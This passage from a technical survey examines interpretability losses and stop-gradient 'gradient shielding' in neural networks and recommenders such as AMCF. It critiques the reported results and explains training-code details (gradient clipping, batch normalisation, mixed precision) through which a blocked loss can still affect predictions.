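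Hammer, Thambawita and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to a network that writes its own linear model. A mesomorphic network takes an input x and outputs a coefficient for each feature, then predicts

f(x) = w₀(x) + Σ_j w_j(x) x_j

The prediction loss doesn't force the coefficients to be a true explanation of the prediction. Suppose the right answer is always x₁ + 3x₂. At the point (2, 4) the answer is 14, which the network can produce with the correct coefficients (1, 3) or with (7, 0). A reader who saw (7, 0) would conclude that x₂ has no effect. The usual penalty on the size of the coefficients, which adds up their absolute values, can make this worse. In this example, (0, 3.5) also gives 14, and its penalty is 3.5, compared with 4 for the correct pair. In one of Hammer and colleagues' tests,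 the network with this penalty set both feature coefficients close to zero and put almost the whole prediction into the intercept w₀.

Local Fidelity Regularization adds a term that tests the coefficients at K nearby points x̃_k:

L_int(x) = (1/K) Σ_k [f(x̃_k) − w₀(x) − Σ_j w_j(x) x̃_kj]²

At the neighbouring point (2, 5), the right answer is 17. The coefficients (1, 3) also give 17, but (7, 0) still give 14, for a squared error of 9.

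Hammer and colleagues compared the mesomorphic network with and without the term on seven public data sets. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. With the term, AUROC was higher on five data sets and lower on two, and the average rose from 0.808 to 0.818. The largest gain was 0.039. The largest drop was 0.035, on a data set with 1,636 features where tuning selected a stronger penalty than was best on the test data.

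Each version had 50 tuning trials, but the average gain of 0.010 is weak evidence of an improvement because the comparison gives one value per data set and no spread over seeds. Plain logistic regression, which is easy to interpret, averaged 0.820.

To test the explanations, Hammer and colleagues ran ten seeds on artificial data with known answers. On the hardest data set, the error in the coefficients, which is closely related to the training term, fell from 3.95 to 0.13. Scores for how well the explanations rank the features, which the term does not train directly, mostly changed little, although one rose from 0.34 to 0.81 on that same data set.

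### Monosemanticity losses

Researchers call a unit in a network monosemantic if it responds to a single concept, such as polar bears, and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Nasiri-Sarvi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *MonoLoss*, turn an existing score for this property into a loss. Let a_kn be the response of unit k to image n, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let s_nm be the similarity of images n and m according to a separate, frozen network. The score of unit k is

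MS_k = Σ a_kn a_km s_nm / Σ a_kn a_km

where both sums run over all pairs of images. It is the average similarity of two images that both activate the unit, with more weight on strong responses. The loss is 1 minus the average score of the active units. Because it leaves out inactive units, a network can also lower it by silencing units that are hard to clean up.

Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the loss while fine-tuning two pre-trained image networks, ResNet-50 and a version of CLIP trained on captioned images. Applying the loss to the last layer led to overfitting, so they inserted a new linear layer before the classification head and applied it there. ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-1K rose from 80.34% with λ = 0 to 80.93% with λ = 0.1, the largest gain in the study. At the three smaller nonzero values of λ, accuracy was between 80.25% and 80.31%, slightly below the baseline.

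Across both networks, three data sets and four positive values of λ, accuracy was above the baseline in 17 of 24 cases and below it in seven. Most differences were tiny. The best gain for ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, for example, was 0.17 points, or 17 images out of 10,000. The paper doesn't report how many seeds were used for fine-tuning, and it highlights the best λ for each network and data set, which favours the loss. It is also unclear whether the λ = 0 networks have the extra layer.

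The ResNet-50 gain may come from CLIP rather than from monosemantic units. A frozen CLIP network computes the similarities s_nm, so the loss transfers some of what CLIP learned from its captions. Training with a loss that uses the same similarities without encouraging monosemantic units would distinguish between the two explanations.

The evidence that fine-tuned networks become more interpretable consists of example images. One unit of the ordinary ResNet-50 responded to 2,837 images, including ones of frogs, ships and aeroplanes. The unit of the same rank in the network trained with MonoLoss responded to 73, and the examples shown are all horses.

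Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues measured interpretability more fully in sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a frozen network's embedding as a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Besides the score used in training, they measured the share of a unit's activating images that belong to its most common class. This share rose in all 12 combinations of network and autoencoder, in one case from 0.15 to 0.72. Reconstruction became less accurate. In the same case, the share of the embedding's variance that the autoencoder reproduced fell from 0.787 to 0.763. With another network, the strongest setting left nearly 40% of the units with a score of zero. These runs used a single seed.

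### Concept-separation losses

Another way to make an embedding legible is to keep different concepts apart in it. Sheth and Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, proposed a concept orthogonal loss for this purpose:

L_int = (1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

Here d₁ is the cosine similarity between embeddings of images that agree on a concept, and d₂ is the same for images that disagree on it. (The paper writes both as sums, but its target values of 1 and 0 make sense only for averages.) The λ in this formula sets the balance between the two parts. Each image has one embedding for all its concepts, so if two birds share a wing colour but have different beaks, the loss pulls their embeddings together for the first concept while pushing them towards a right angle for the second.

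Sheth and Kahou tested the orthogonal loss in coop-CBM, a concept bottleneck model with an extra head that predicts the class directly during training. On a data set of 200 bird species with 312 labelled concepts, an ordinary concept bottleneck model reached 80.1% accuracy, coop-CBM 83.6%, and coop-CBM with the orthogonal loss 84.1%. Most of the improvement came from the extra head, which adds a prediction loss. The orthogonal loss added 0.5 points on birds, 0.4 on animals and 0.8 on images of cancer cells. The gain on cells is no larger than the reported spread, which was 0.8 to 0.9 points for cells and 0.2 to 0.3 for birds. Sheth and Kahou did not report the number of runs.

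A standard network scored 82.3% on the birds, below both versions of coop-CBM, but it had no access to the concept labels, which could account for the gap. Concept accuracy rose from 93.9% to 97.3% with the orthogonal loss. Both versions train on the concept labels through another loss, so comparing them isolates the effect of the orthogonal loss reasonably well.

A similar penalty instead lowered accuracy in a different setting. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk (2024), in *Interpretable Multi-task Learning with Shared Variable Embeddings*, trained one network on 121 small classification data sets and built the embedding of every input column from a shared set of 128 vectors. To make those vectors more independent, they added a penalty that is lowest when all the vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. Average accuracy was 75.5% with the penalty's weight at zero and between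 71.4% and 74.5% at the five positive weights. With a penalty based on entropy, it was between 67.8% and 71.9%.

The paper reports no spread over seeds. It also gives 81.5% accuracy for its basic model with shared vectors and no penalty, six points above the zero-weight run in the orthogonality sweep, so something besides the penalty must differ between the two. Within the sweep, though, every positive weight gave lower accuracy than zero.

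The effects may differ in sign because Sheth and Kahou's loss separates images that human annotators labelled differently, and those labels help identify the species. Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk's penalty separates all the shared vectors, whether or not this helps the prediction tasks. A penalty can also target how much a concept model relies on unnamed information. For this kind of penalty, Debot and Marra found that designers could choose how much accuracy to give up for interpretability.

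### Correlations between models

Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability Can Boost Its Interpretability*, approached the question by comparing finished networks. They projected each network's embedding onto a library of concepts, kept only the strongest few, and trained a linear classifier on those. Their Inherent Interpretability Score is based on the ratio

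accuracy from the concepts / accuracy from the full embedding

which they average over different numbers of concepts kept. Among 14 well-known image networks, more accurate ones generally had higher scores. On the bird data, for example, an 18-layer ResNet had an accuracy of 63.4% and a score of 0.695, and a 152-layer one had 68.0% and 0.780. The pattern held for four kinds of concept library and several data sets.

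A correlation between accuracy and interpretability across networks doesn't show that adding an interpretability loss will raise a network's accuracy, because the networks also differ in size, design and sometimes training data. Suppose a small network has an accuracy of 70% and an interpretability score of 0.90, while a large one has 80% and 0.95. An interpretability loss might move the small network to 69% and 0.92, and the large one to 79% and 0.97. The large network would still be both more accurate and more interpretable than the small one, even though the loss had lowered the accuracy of each by one percentage point. Gao and colleagues' language models followed a similar pattern as their size and sparsity varied.

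The score itself may contribute to the correlation, because a network that separates the classes cleanly can lose much of its embedding and still classify well, whether or not a person can interpret the remaining directions. Shen and colleagues also note that the score is high at the start of training because both accuracies are low.

One loss, added to individual networks, trains a second classifier that receives the embedding only through 200 learned directions, with the weakest set to zero. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 1.7 points for ResNet-50, from 75.66% to 77.36%, and by 0.2 to 0.5 points for three other networks. But the baseline networks had no further training, while the new versions were trained for 200 more epochs (passes through the data) with techniques that often raise accuracy by themselves. The gain could have come from the extra training or those techniques rather than the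 loss.

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to a fair test. After 100 epochs, ResNet-50 reached 76.62% accuracy when the second classifier could use all 200 directions, 77.07% when the method zeroed a tenth of them, and 76.67% when it zeroed nine tenths. About two thirds of the best gain over the original network appeared without any sparsity. The paper does not report how much these figures vary across seeds. In the full 200-epoch run, the interpretability score, which is close to the quantity being optimized, rose only from 0.953 to 0.958. The learned directions have no names.

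The table gives the change in accuracy from adding each term, or the change in error where the study measured that.

| Loss | Study | Sign for prediction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additivity penalty | Di Cecco | Worse on housing data | Error 0.370 to 0.378 at λ = 0.1, 0.470 at the strongest penalty |
| Mask sparsity | Formby and colleagues | Worse | −1.1 points on whole images, −7.7 on masked ones |
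| Local fidelity (ExpO) | Plumb and colleagues | Better or unchanged | Lower error on 3 of 7 regression data sets |
| Local fidelity (mesomorphic) | Hammer and colleagues | Mixed | AUROC +0.010 on average, from −0.035 to +0.039 |
| MonoLoss | Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues | Mostly better, within noise in many cases | −0.1 to +0.6 points |
| Concept orthogonal loss | Sheth and Kahou | Better | +0.4 to +0.8 points |
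| Orthogonal shared vectors | Żelaszczyk and Mańdziuk | Worse | −1.0 to −4.1 points |
| Sparse second classifier | Shen and colleagues | Better, but baseline had no extra training | +0.2 to +1.7 points |

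## Blocking the gradient at the item embedding of a recommender

Pan and colleagues designed Attentive Multitask Collaborative Filtering (AMCF) so that a recommender can learn to explain its film embeddings by genre without the explanation changing them. They start from an ordinary recommender, the base model, which predicts a rating from a user's embedding q and a film's embedding u (the z of the earlier sections). They then add an interpretation part and a stop-gradient, which they call a "gradient shielding trick".

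### From embedding to explanation

Each genre k has a vector ψ_k with as many entries as the film's embedding. An attention network, a small network that outputs weights, gives the film a weight a_k for each genre. The weighted genre vectors add up to a reconstruction of the film:

v̂ = Σ a_k ψ_k

The interpretability loss L_int is the distance ‖v̂ − u‖, averaged over the observed ratings. The prediction loss L_pred is the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of the predicted ratings, and training minimises L_pred + λL_int.

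The gradient of L_int stops at u, so only L_pred updates the film's embedding, while L_int trains the genre vectors and the attention network. User embeddings don't appear in L_int, so they need no stop-gradient. The stop-gradient has to cover every place where the interpretation part uses u. If the attention network takes u as input, detaching u only in the distance would still let the gradient of L_int reach the film's embedding through the weights a_k.

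To explain a rating, AMCF treats a genre as if it were a film. Replacing u with ψ_k in the base model, and leaving out the terms for generous users and popular films, gives the user's general liking for genre k. Using a_kψ_k instead gives the genre's contribution to the user's liking for one film. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, two users rated the same film highly. AMCF attributed one rating mainly to action and the other more to science fiction and war. It attributed a third user's low rating of the film mainly to a dislike of action.

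Pan and colleagues write that AMCF bases its recommendations on the attention weights, but in their equations the predicted rating comes from u, not from those weights. Pan's 2022 dissertation, *Interpretable Machine Learning and Applications*, presents AMCF among post hoc methods, which interpret a model without replacing it. That description is better, and it leaves open whether the explanation is faithful to the prediction.

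### Lemma 1

The sums of multiples of the genre vectors make up only part of the embedding space, a subspace called their span. The point in the span nearest to u is v, the orthogonal projection of u, and the remainder b = u − v is perpendicular to the span. Pan and colleagues interpret v as what the film shares with others of its genres and b as what is particular to the film.

The explanation should match v, but L_int compares v̂ with u. Lemma 1 states that the same weights are best either way:

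argmin_a ‖v̂ − v‖ = argmin_a ‖v̂ − u‖

The proof uses Pythagoras' theorem. Both v̂ and v lie in the subspace, and b is perpendicular to it, so

‖v̂ − u‖² = ‖v̂ − v‖² + ‖b‖²

Only the first term on the right depends on the weights a, so the weights that minimise the distance to u also minimise the distance to v.

If a film has u = (3, 4) and a single genre, comedy, with ψ = (1, 0), its reconstruction is (a, 0), and the squared distance from u is (a − 3)² + 16. Setting a = 3 gives v = (3, 0), b = (0, 4) and L_int = 4, the lowest L_int that any choice of a can reach.

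The proof treats the genre vectors as fixed, but L_int trains them along with the weights. When a genre vector turns, the subspace turns with it, and both v and b change. If the comedy vector turned to (0.6, 0.8), it would point in the same direction as the film's embedding, and a weight of 5 would bring L_int to zero even though the film would be no more of a comedy than before. With many films, L_int turns the genre vectors towards the directions in which the embeddings are largest, even if those directions have little to do with genre. The genre labels that AMCF takes as input should limit this. For example, if the attention network can give weight only to a film's listed genres, only comedies will shape the comedy vector. The paper gives no formula for the network, so it isn't clear how strong this limit is.

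Attention networks usually produce positive weights that sum to one. If AMCF's does, the weight on a film's only genre must be 1, and the reconstruction in the example is (1, 0) instead of (3, 0). The lemma is still true, since the equation above holds for any weights, but a_k is then no longer the film's true coefficient on genre k.

The coefficients are also unique only if the genre vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The vectors cannot be independent when there are more genres than embedding entries. Pan and colleagues tested embeddings with 20, 80 and 120 entries, and one of their data sets has 29 genres, so the assumption fails for that data set at 20 entries. With 18 genres and 20 entries, independent genre vectors leave only two dimensions for b. Unrestricted weights could then reconstruct most film embeddings well even if the genre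 vectors were meaningless. Their tests of the explanations used 120 entries, which avoids both problems.

### What the shield prevents

Suppose a user has the embedding q = (1, 0.5). The predicted rating for the film at (3, 4) is 1 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 5. Without b, the film's embedding would be (3, 0) and the prediction would be 3, so b, the part of the embedding that comedy doesn't explain, contributes two of the five stars.

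Without a stop-gradient, L_int would shrink b, the part of u outside the span of the genre vectors. At the best weights, the gradient of L_int with respect to u is b/‖b‖, here (0, 1), so gradient descent shortens b and leaves v unchanged. Because L_int is a distance and not a squared distance, this gradient has length 1 however short b becomes. If nothing opposed it, it would shrink b to zero.

The prediction loss does oppose it. Suppose half the users who rate the film have the embedding (1, 0.5) and half have (1, −0.5). They like comedy equally but disagree about this film, giving it 5 and 1 on average. Individual ratings scatter around those averages with a standard deviation of 0.85, close to AMCF's best error on one of its data sets. If the user embeddings stay fixed and y is the second entry of u, which is also the length of b, the loss to minimise is

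√(0.85² + (2 − 0.5y)²) + λy

The table shows where training would settle with and without the shield.

| λ | Length of b, open loss | RMSE, open loss | Length of b, shielded | RMSE, shielded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 0.850 | 4.00 | 0.850 |
| 0.05 | 3.83 | 0.854 | 4.00 | 0.850 |
| 0.3 | 2.73 | 1.063 | 4.00 | 0.850 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.173 | 4.00 | 0.850 |

With the open loss at λ = 0.5, b shrinks to zero and the model predicts a rating of 3 for both groups of users. At λ = 0.05, the value Pan and colleagues used, the open loss raises the error by only 0.004. The increase might be even smaller if the user embeddings could also change, because shrinking b and enlarging the users' second entries to compensate leaves every predicted rating unchanged.

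### Accuracy and genre preferences

Pan and colleagues tested AMCF on three sets of film ratings: MovieLens 100K (100,000 ratings), MovieLens 1M (about a million) and Yahoo Movies (about 211,000). The MovieLens sets have 18 genres and Yahoo has 29. They added AMCF to three base models. SVD is their name for the matrix factorization of Koren and colleagues. Neural collaborative filtering (NCF) uses a neural network to combine the user and film embeddings, and a factorization machine (FM) adds up interactions between pairs of input features. They kept the settings tuned for each base model when they added AMCF. The table gives the RMSE of each base model with and without AMCF, for embeddings with 120 entries.

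| Data set | SVD | SVD + AMCF | NCF | NCF + AMCF | FM | FM + AMCF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.907 | 0.907 | 0.936 | 0.934 | 0.929 | 0.931 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.853 | 0.851 | 0.892 | 0.889 | 0.913 | 0.915 |
| Yahoo Movies | 1.014 | 1.010 | 1.028 | 1.025 | 1.039 | 1.041 |

There are 27 such pairs across the three embedding sizes. The error was lower with AMCF in 12, higher in nine and equal in six. The absolute difference averaged about 0.002 and was at most 0.006. A linear regression that predicts each user's ratings from genres alone did much worse, with an RMSE of 1.032 on MovieLens 1M.

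A complete block leaves the base model's training unchanged, so even these small differences need an explanation. Random seeds are the obvious one, but the direction of the differences depends on the base model. AMCF had a lower error than NCF in seven of nine comparisons, but it had a higher error than the factorization machine in six and never a lower one. Some detail of the implementation may therefore have differed between the paired runs, or the block may have been incomplete. The paper does not report how much the error varied across seeds, which would help to decide among these explanations.

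To score the explanations, Pan and colleagues needed to know which genres each user likes. Users had not reported this, so they estimated it from the ratings. For each film a user rated, they calculated how far the rating exceeded the one expected from the user's and the film's averages, then added up these amounts by genre. The measure T1@3 is the share of users whose top genre by this total is among the three that the model ranks highest. B1@3 is the equivalent measure for the most disliked genre.

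| Data set | T1@3, AMCF | T1@3, linear regression | B1@3, AMCF | B1@3, linear regression | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 0.500 | 0.628 | 0.481 | 0.668 | 0.167 |
| MovieLens 1M | 0.461 | 0.572 | 0.403 | 0.565 | 0.167 |
| Yahoo Movies | 0.413 | 0.630 | 0.409 | 0.648 | 0.103 |

AMCF does far better than chance, but Pan and colleagues go too far in calling it comparable to the linear regression, which scores 0.11 to 0.24 higher. The test favours the regression, which fits ratings directly from genres, because the substitute for the true preferences adds up ratings by genre. Beating chance is weak evidence, since genres with many films tend to have the largest totals, and naming the same few common genres for every user might also beat it. The paper has no such baseline. AMCF compares better with the regression at explaining why a user likes a particular film. Its cosine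 similarity with the substitute preferences was 0.353 on MovieLens 1M, against 0.322 for the regression, although it was slightly behind on Yahoo.

The experiment didn't test AMCF without the shield, so it shows that a recommender can gain genre explanations and keep its accuracy, but not how much the shield contributed. In the two-group example above, removing the shield at λ = 0.05 raised the error by 0.004, less than the largest difference between AMCF and a base model. An unshielded AMCF might therefore have been about as accurate as the shielded one. The shield might also make the explanations of preferences worse, which the experiment doesn't measure either. Pan's dissertation repeats the results two years later without adding the comparison. A useful test would train shielded and unshielded versions with the same seeds, at λ = 0.05 and at several larger values.

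### What λ still controls

With a full block, no weight receives gradients from both losses, so λ only scales the gradient for the genre vectors and the attention network, and no longer trades one loss off against the other.

Under plain gradient descent, multiplying the interpretation part's gradients by λ is the same as multiplying its step size by λ. With λ = 0.05, its steps are a twentieth as long as they would be at λ = 1, so it may need more training to reach the same fit. Adam, a common optimiser, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size, so multiplying all of those gradients by 0.05 makes almost no difference.

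λ matters more when something else acts on the same weights. If training also penalises long genre vectors, λ sets the balance between that penalty and L_int. It can even affect the predictions if the two halves share a rule, such as one that scales down the whole gradient when it gets too long, or one that stops training when the total loss stops falling.

Pan and colleagues set λ to 0.05 because it "demonstrated better performance compared to other selections", but they don't specify whether they mean the ratings or the explanations. If the accuracy of the ratings varied with λ, either the differences were due to chance or the two halves were not fully separate. Neither the paper nor the README of the released code, *AMCF*, by the GitHub user pd90506, names the optimiser.

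### Later recommenders

*RecXplainer* (2022) lists AMCF as one of only two earlier methods that explain this type of recommender through attributes such as genre. Several later designs also protect the recommender from the explanation, but they do so by training the recommender first, freezing its weights and then fitting the explanation. This protects the predictions as fully as AMCF's gradient block does, and the explanation is fitted to embeddings that no longer change. However, it requires a second round of training, which has to be repeated whenever the recommender changes.

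*Shielded RecRL* (Tiwari and Chauhan, 2026) uses the term "gradient shielding" for freezing, without citing AMCF. Its recommender suggests books, and a language model with 1.1 billion parameters learns by reinforcement learning to write a short reason for each suggestion. Ranking quality, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.230 before training and 0.231 after. Freezing all but guarantees that the two scores will be this close, but a frozen ranking shouldn't have changed even by 0.001.

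The paper presents its ablation study as confirming the shielding strategy, but the study varies only the settings used to train the language model and never removes the shield. The reported 22.5% rise in clicks is also weak evidence that the explanations help. The clicks are simulated with a formula that adds a bonus for an appealing explanation, so higher-scoring explanations automatically produce more clicks.

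L_int doesn't depend on the user's embedding, even though that embedding determines how much a reconstruction error affects the rating. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025) address this weakness in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the embeddings of a frozen recommender and add a loss for any change in the predicted scores when the reconstructed embeddings replace the originals. The gradient of this loss passes back through the frozen scoring function to the autoencoder but doesn't update the recommender's weights.

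They tested this on MovieLens 1M with matrix factorization and NCF. Without the extra loss, the top 30 recommendations computed from the reconstructed embeddings agreed poorly with the original ones. Increasing the weight of this loss improved the agreement, but the score for how cleanly each unit matched a single concept was highest at intermediate weights. Training used no genre labels, yet the 50 films that most strongly activated one unit of the matrix factorization autoencoder were all comedies. The units for horror and science fiction were just as pure, but only 60% of the top 50 films for the action unit were action films. With NCF, no unit matched action films in general, although one matched those of the 1990s.

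In *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026) applied a similar autoencoder to frozen embeddings of about 182,000 fashion products. Changing the activity of units associated with women's clothing shifted the mix of men's and women's products in the recommendations. Operators can therefore use an explanation that never influenced a recommender's training to alter its recommendations.

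Other designs deliberately let the explanation influence the recommender. The system in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025) alternates between training the part that writes explanations while the recommender stays fixed and training the recommender while the explanations stay fixed. No single step mixes the two gradients, but the recommender uses the explanations to make predictions, so its weights adapt to them over time.

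The model in *On the Relationship between Explanation and Recommendation* (2021) learns to rank both items and candidate explanations, with a weight that balances the two tasks. Tuning that weight for the best explanations slightly reduced recommendation accuracy compared with training on recommendations alone. But some weights improved both tasks, and fully blocking the explanation gradient would have prevented the improvement in recommendations.

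## What a stop-gradient guarantees and how to test it

AMCF's ratings differed slightly from those of its base models, although a complete block should make them identical when both runs use the same random numbers. The proof of this guarantee is short, but it depends on several conditions in the training code, most of which can fail without an error message.

### Why the shared weights follow the same path

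As before, θ, φ and ψ are the weights of the encoder, the prediction head and the interpretation part. *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads* (Shen, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) defines stop-gradient in a form that suits a proof. It writes the loss as a function of two copies of the weights, with Θ₁ wherever a gradient may pass and Θ₂ wherever a stop-gradient blocks it. Both copies equal the current weights when the loss is computed, and the update uses the derivative with respect to Θ₁ only.

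Under a full block, θ and φ occur in L_int only behind a stop-gradient, if they occur at all. L_int therefore adds exactly zero to their gradients, whatever the values of λ and ψ. With step size η, and with B_t for the batch of training examples at step t, gradient descent gives

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η ∂L_pred/∂θ (θ_t, φ_t, B_t)

φ_{t+1} = φ_t − η ∂L_pred/∂φ (θ_t, φ_t, B_t)

ψ_{t+1} = ψ_t − ηλ ∂L_int/∂ψ (θ_t, φ_t, ψ_t, B_t)

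The first two lines contain neither ψ nor λ and are the same as the updates in a run without the interpretability loss. If the runs with and without this loss have the same θ and φ at step t and see the same batch, they compute the same gradients for θ and φ and therefore have the same values at step t + 1. The same seed gives both runs the same initial θ and φ, so by induction these match at every step. The argument has to include φ because the gradient for θ depends on it.

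Optimisers such as Adam also store running averages of each weight's past gradients. If these averages are equal in both runs at step t, they are equal at step t + 1, so the induction covers them too.

A full block therefore gives the same predictor as training the model alone, freezing it and fitting the interpretation part afterwards. The interpretation parts can still differ because, under a block, ψ trains on embeddings that are still changing. The guarantee also means that the interpretability loss cannot improve accuracy.

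### An update that minimises no single loss

An open loss has a simple description: training descends L_pred + λL_int. A blocked loss generally has no such description. Take a single film with a one-number embedding z and a genre vector ψ, also one number, with L_pred = (z − 3)² and L_int = (z − ψ)². The blocked slopes are

for z: 2(z − 3)

for ψ: 2λ(ψ − z)

If these were the slopes of a smooth function J(z, ψ), differentiating the first with respect to ψ would give the same result as differentiating the second with respect to z, because the order of differentiation wouldn't matter. The results are 0 and −2λ, so no such J exists. *Flow Map Learning via Nongradient Vector Flow* (2026) uses the same test on a method for training image generators and describes its stop-gradient updates as a two-player game.

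Rules that let some of the auxiliary gradient through can also produce updates that are not the gradient of any single loss. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) gives an example for a rule that admits the auxiliary gradient according to how well it agrees with the main one. The main loss is aθ₁ everywhere, and the auxiliary loss matches it inside one small square and is zero elsewhere. Adding up the slopes along a route between two points gives 2a if the route avoids the square and 3a if it runs along the square's edge. If the update were the gradient of a single loss, both routes would give the same total.

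We can still describe each blocked step as gradient descent on a loss if we let the loss change from step to step. *Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this by replacing each blocked quantity with its current value and recomputing that value before the next step.

Shen, Goldstein and colleagues warn that updates without an underlying loss can cycle and never settle. This is a concern when the blocked and unblocked terms share weights. In temporal-difference learning, for example, a network adjusts its estimate of a state's value towards a target that it computes with the same weights. JAX's *Higher-order derivatives* gives a three-weight example in which the update is (1.2, 2.4, −1.2) with a stop-gradient on the target and (−1.2, 1.2, −1.2) without one, so the stop-gradient reverses the direction in which the first weight moves.

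Training is much less likely to loop when a stop-gradient fully blocks the interpretability loss's gradient, because θ and φ then descend L_pred regardless of ψ. Once they settle, ψ descends L_int on a fixed embedding.

Because there is no single loss being minimized, the total L_pred + λL_int can rise while training is working correctly. Suppose two comedies have embeddings 1 and −1, their best values for prediction are 3 and −3, and the comedy vector is at 0. With λ = 5, the total is 8 + 5 × 2 = 18. A blocked step of size 0.1 moves the embeddings to 1.4 and −1.4 and leaves the comedy vector where it is. L_pred falls from 8 to 5.12, but L_int rises from 2 to 3.92, so the total rises to 24.72. Any procedure that relies on the total falling, such as a rule for choosing the step size, can therefore go wrong.

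### How the second loss can still affect predictions

In the PyTorch forum thread *Training additional layer without hurting original model performance*, a user attached a second head to detached features from the middle of a network and gave each model its own optimiser, but the main model still performed worse than when trained alone. The thread includes no numbers, and nobody in it identified the cause. The difference may have been chance, but several common parts of training code can also link two losses despite a detach.

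Gradient clipping can let the interpretability loss affect the prediction weights despite a stop-gradient. Engineers often limit the gradient's length, or norm, so that one unusual batch can't cause a huge step. PyTorch's *torch.nn.utils.clip_grad_norm_* computes a single norm over all the parameters it receives, as if their gradients formed one long vector. Suppose the gradient has norm 0.6 for the prediction weights and 0.8 for the interpretation part, and the limit is 0.5. The combined norm is √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1.0, so clipping halves both gradients and leaves the prediction weights a gradient of norm 0.3. Without the interpretability loss, clipping would have reduced 0.6 only to 0.5. The interpretability loss therefore makes the step for the prediction weights 40% shorter, even though it contributes no gradient to them.

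The norm of the interpretation gradient is proportional to λ, so λ again affects the predictor. In the table, the prediction gradient stays at 0.6 and the limit at 0.5.

| Norm of interpretation gradient | Combined norm | Prediction gradient after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 1.6 | 1.71 | 0.18 |

Under plain gradient descent, this acts like a smaller step size that varies from batch to batch. Adam would cancel a constant reduction but not one that keeps changing. Clipping the gradients of the prediction weights and the interpretation part in two separate calls fixes the problem.

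Another possibility is that L_int reaches the prediction weights by a second path. Detaching z only stops L_int's gradient from reaching the encoder through z, and does not protect φ. Suppose the interpretation part reuses the prediction head to convert genres into ratings, and L_int includes those ratings. L_int then changes φ, which changes the gradient of L_pred with respect to θ at the next step. Tied weights, which two parts of a network share, have the same effect.

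A detach in the code therefore doesn't by itself show that a model has a full block. Xiao and colleagues' system for reasoning about images detaches the numbers that set how strongly an added loss applies at each position, but deliberately lets the loss train the language model by another route. The stop-gradient prevents the model from lowering the loss by shrinking those numbers. Removing it reduced average accuracy on five benchmarks from 63.7% to 62.6%.

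Modifying a detached tensor in place can also change predictions directly. The tensor that detach returns shares memory with the original, so an in-place change to either appears in both, according to PyTorch's documentation. If the interpretation part rescales the detached embedding in place, the prediction head may read the rescaled values. Copying the tensor after detaching it avoids this.

Batch normalisation can create a link that involves no gradient at all. A batch-normalisation layer rescales its inputs using the mean and variance of the current batch during training, and using running averages of them afterwards. According to Keras' *BatchNormalization layer*, each call in training mode updates the average by the rule

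moving mean ← momentum × moving mean + (1 − momentum) × batch mean

Suppose a feature averages 0 on the rating data and 1 on a separate set of concept-labelled examples, and training alternates between the two with a momentum of 0.9. The running average ends up alternating between about 0.47 and 0.53. When the model is in use, the layer subtracts about 0.5 instead of 0, so the predictions shift even though the trained weights are the same.

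One reply in the forum thread suggested obtaining the features from a forward pass with gradients switched off. In a loop that already runs the main model once, this adds a second pass. Switching off gradients also doesn't stop the averages from updating, because in PyTorch's source code the update depends on whether the layer is in training mode. Reusing the embedding from the first pass is safer. If the concept labels belong to other examples, the encoder can process those examples in evaluation mode.

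Random numbers can also link the two halves. A program usually uses one shared generator to set initial weights, order the data and choose which units dropout switches off. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) explains how to seed it so that repeated runs produce the same series. If the interpretation part takes numbers from that series, everything drawn later changes. For example, creating the attention network before the prediction head gives the head different initial weights. This has the same effect as changing the seed, so it adds noise to a comparison but shouldn't lower accuracy on average. Giving the interpretation part its own generator removes the link.

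Mixed-precision training, which uses 16-bit numbers to save time and memory, can link the losses through its scaling factor. Very small gradients would round to zero in 16 bits, so the software multiplies the loss by a large factor before backpropagation and divides the gradients by it afterwards. PyTorch's *grad scaler* starts with a factor of 65,536, halves it whenever a gradient overflows, and doubles it after 2,000 consecutive steps without an overflow. If one optimiser handles all the weights, an overflow in the interpretation part's gradients cancels the encoder's update for that step too.

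With two optimisers, one can skip a step when the other doesn't, but they still share the scale factor if they use the same scaler. PyTorch's *Automatic Mixed Precision examples* says that one step in every several hundred is skipped and that this should not impede convergence, so this link is probably weak. Using a separate scaler for each optimiser removes it.

Finally, the second loss can affect which checkpoint the designer keeps. Suppose λ = 0.5 and training saves two checkpoints, one with L_pred = 0.72 and L_int = 1.00, and a later one with L_pred = 0.75 and L_int = 0.60. The summed losses are 1.22 and 1.05, so choosing by the sum selects the later checkpoint, which predicts worse. The weights at each training step are the same as they would have been without L_int, but the designer keeps those from a different step. A schedule that cuts the step size when the summed loss stops falling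 would change the weights themselves. Checkpoint selection and the step-size schedule should both use only L_pred on validation data.

### Testing an implementation

The quickest test asks the software for the gradient of L_int with respect to every weight in θ and φ. With its default settings, PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad* raises an error if the loss does not depend on one of the weights. With the option `allow_unused=True`, it returns None for each such weight instead:

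`grads = torch.autograd.grad(int_loss, pred_weights, allow_unused=True)`

`assert all(g is None for g in grads)`

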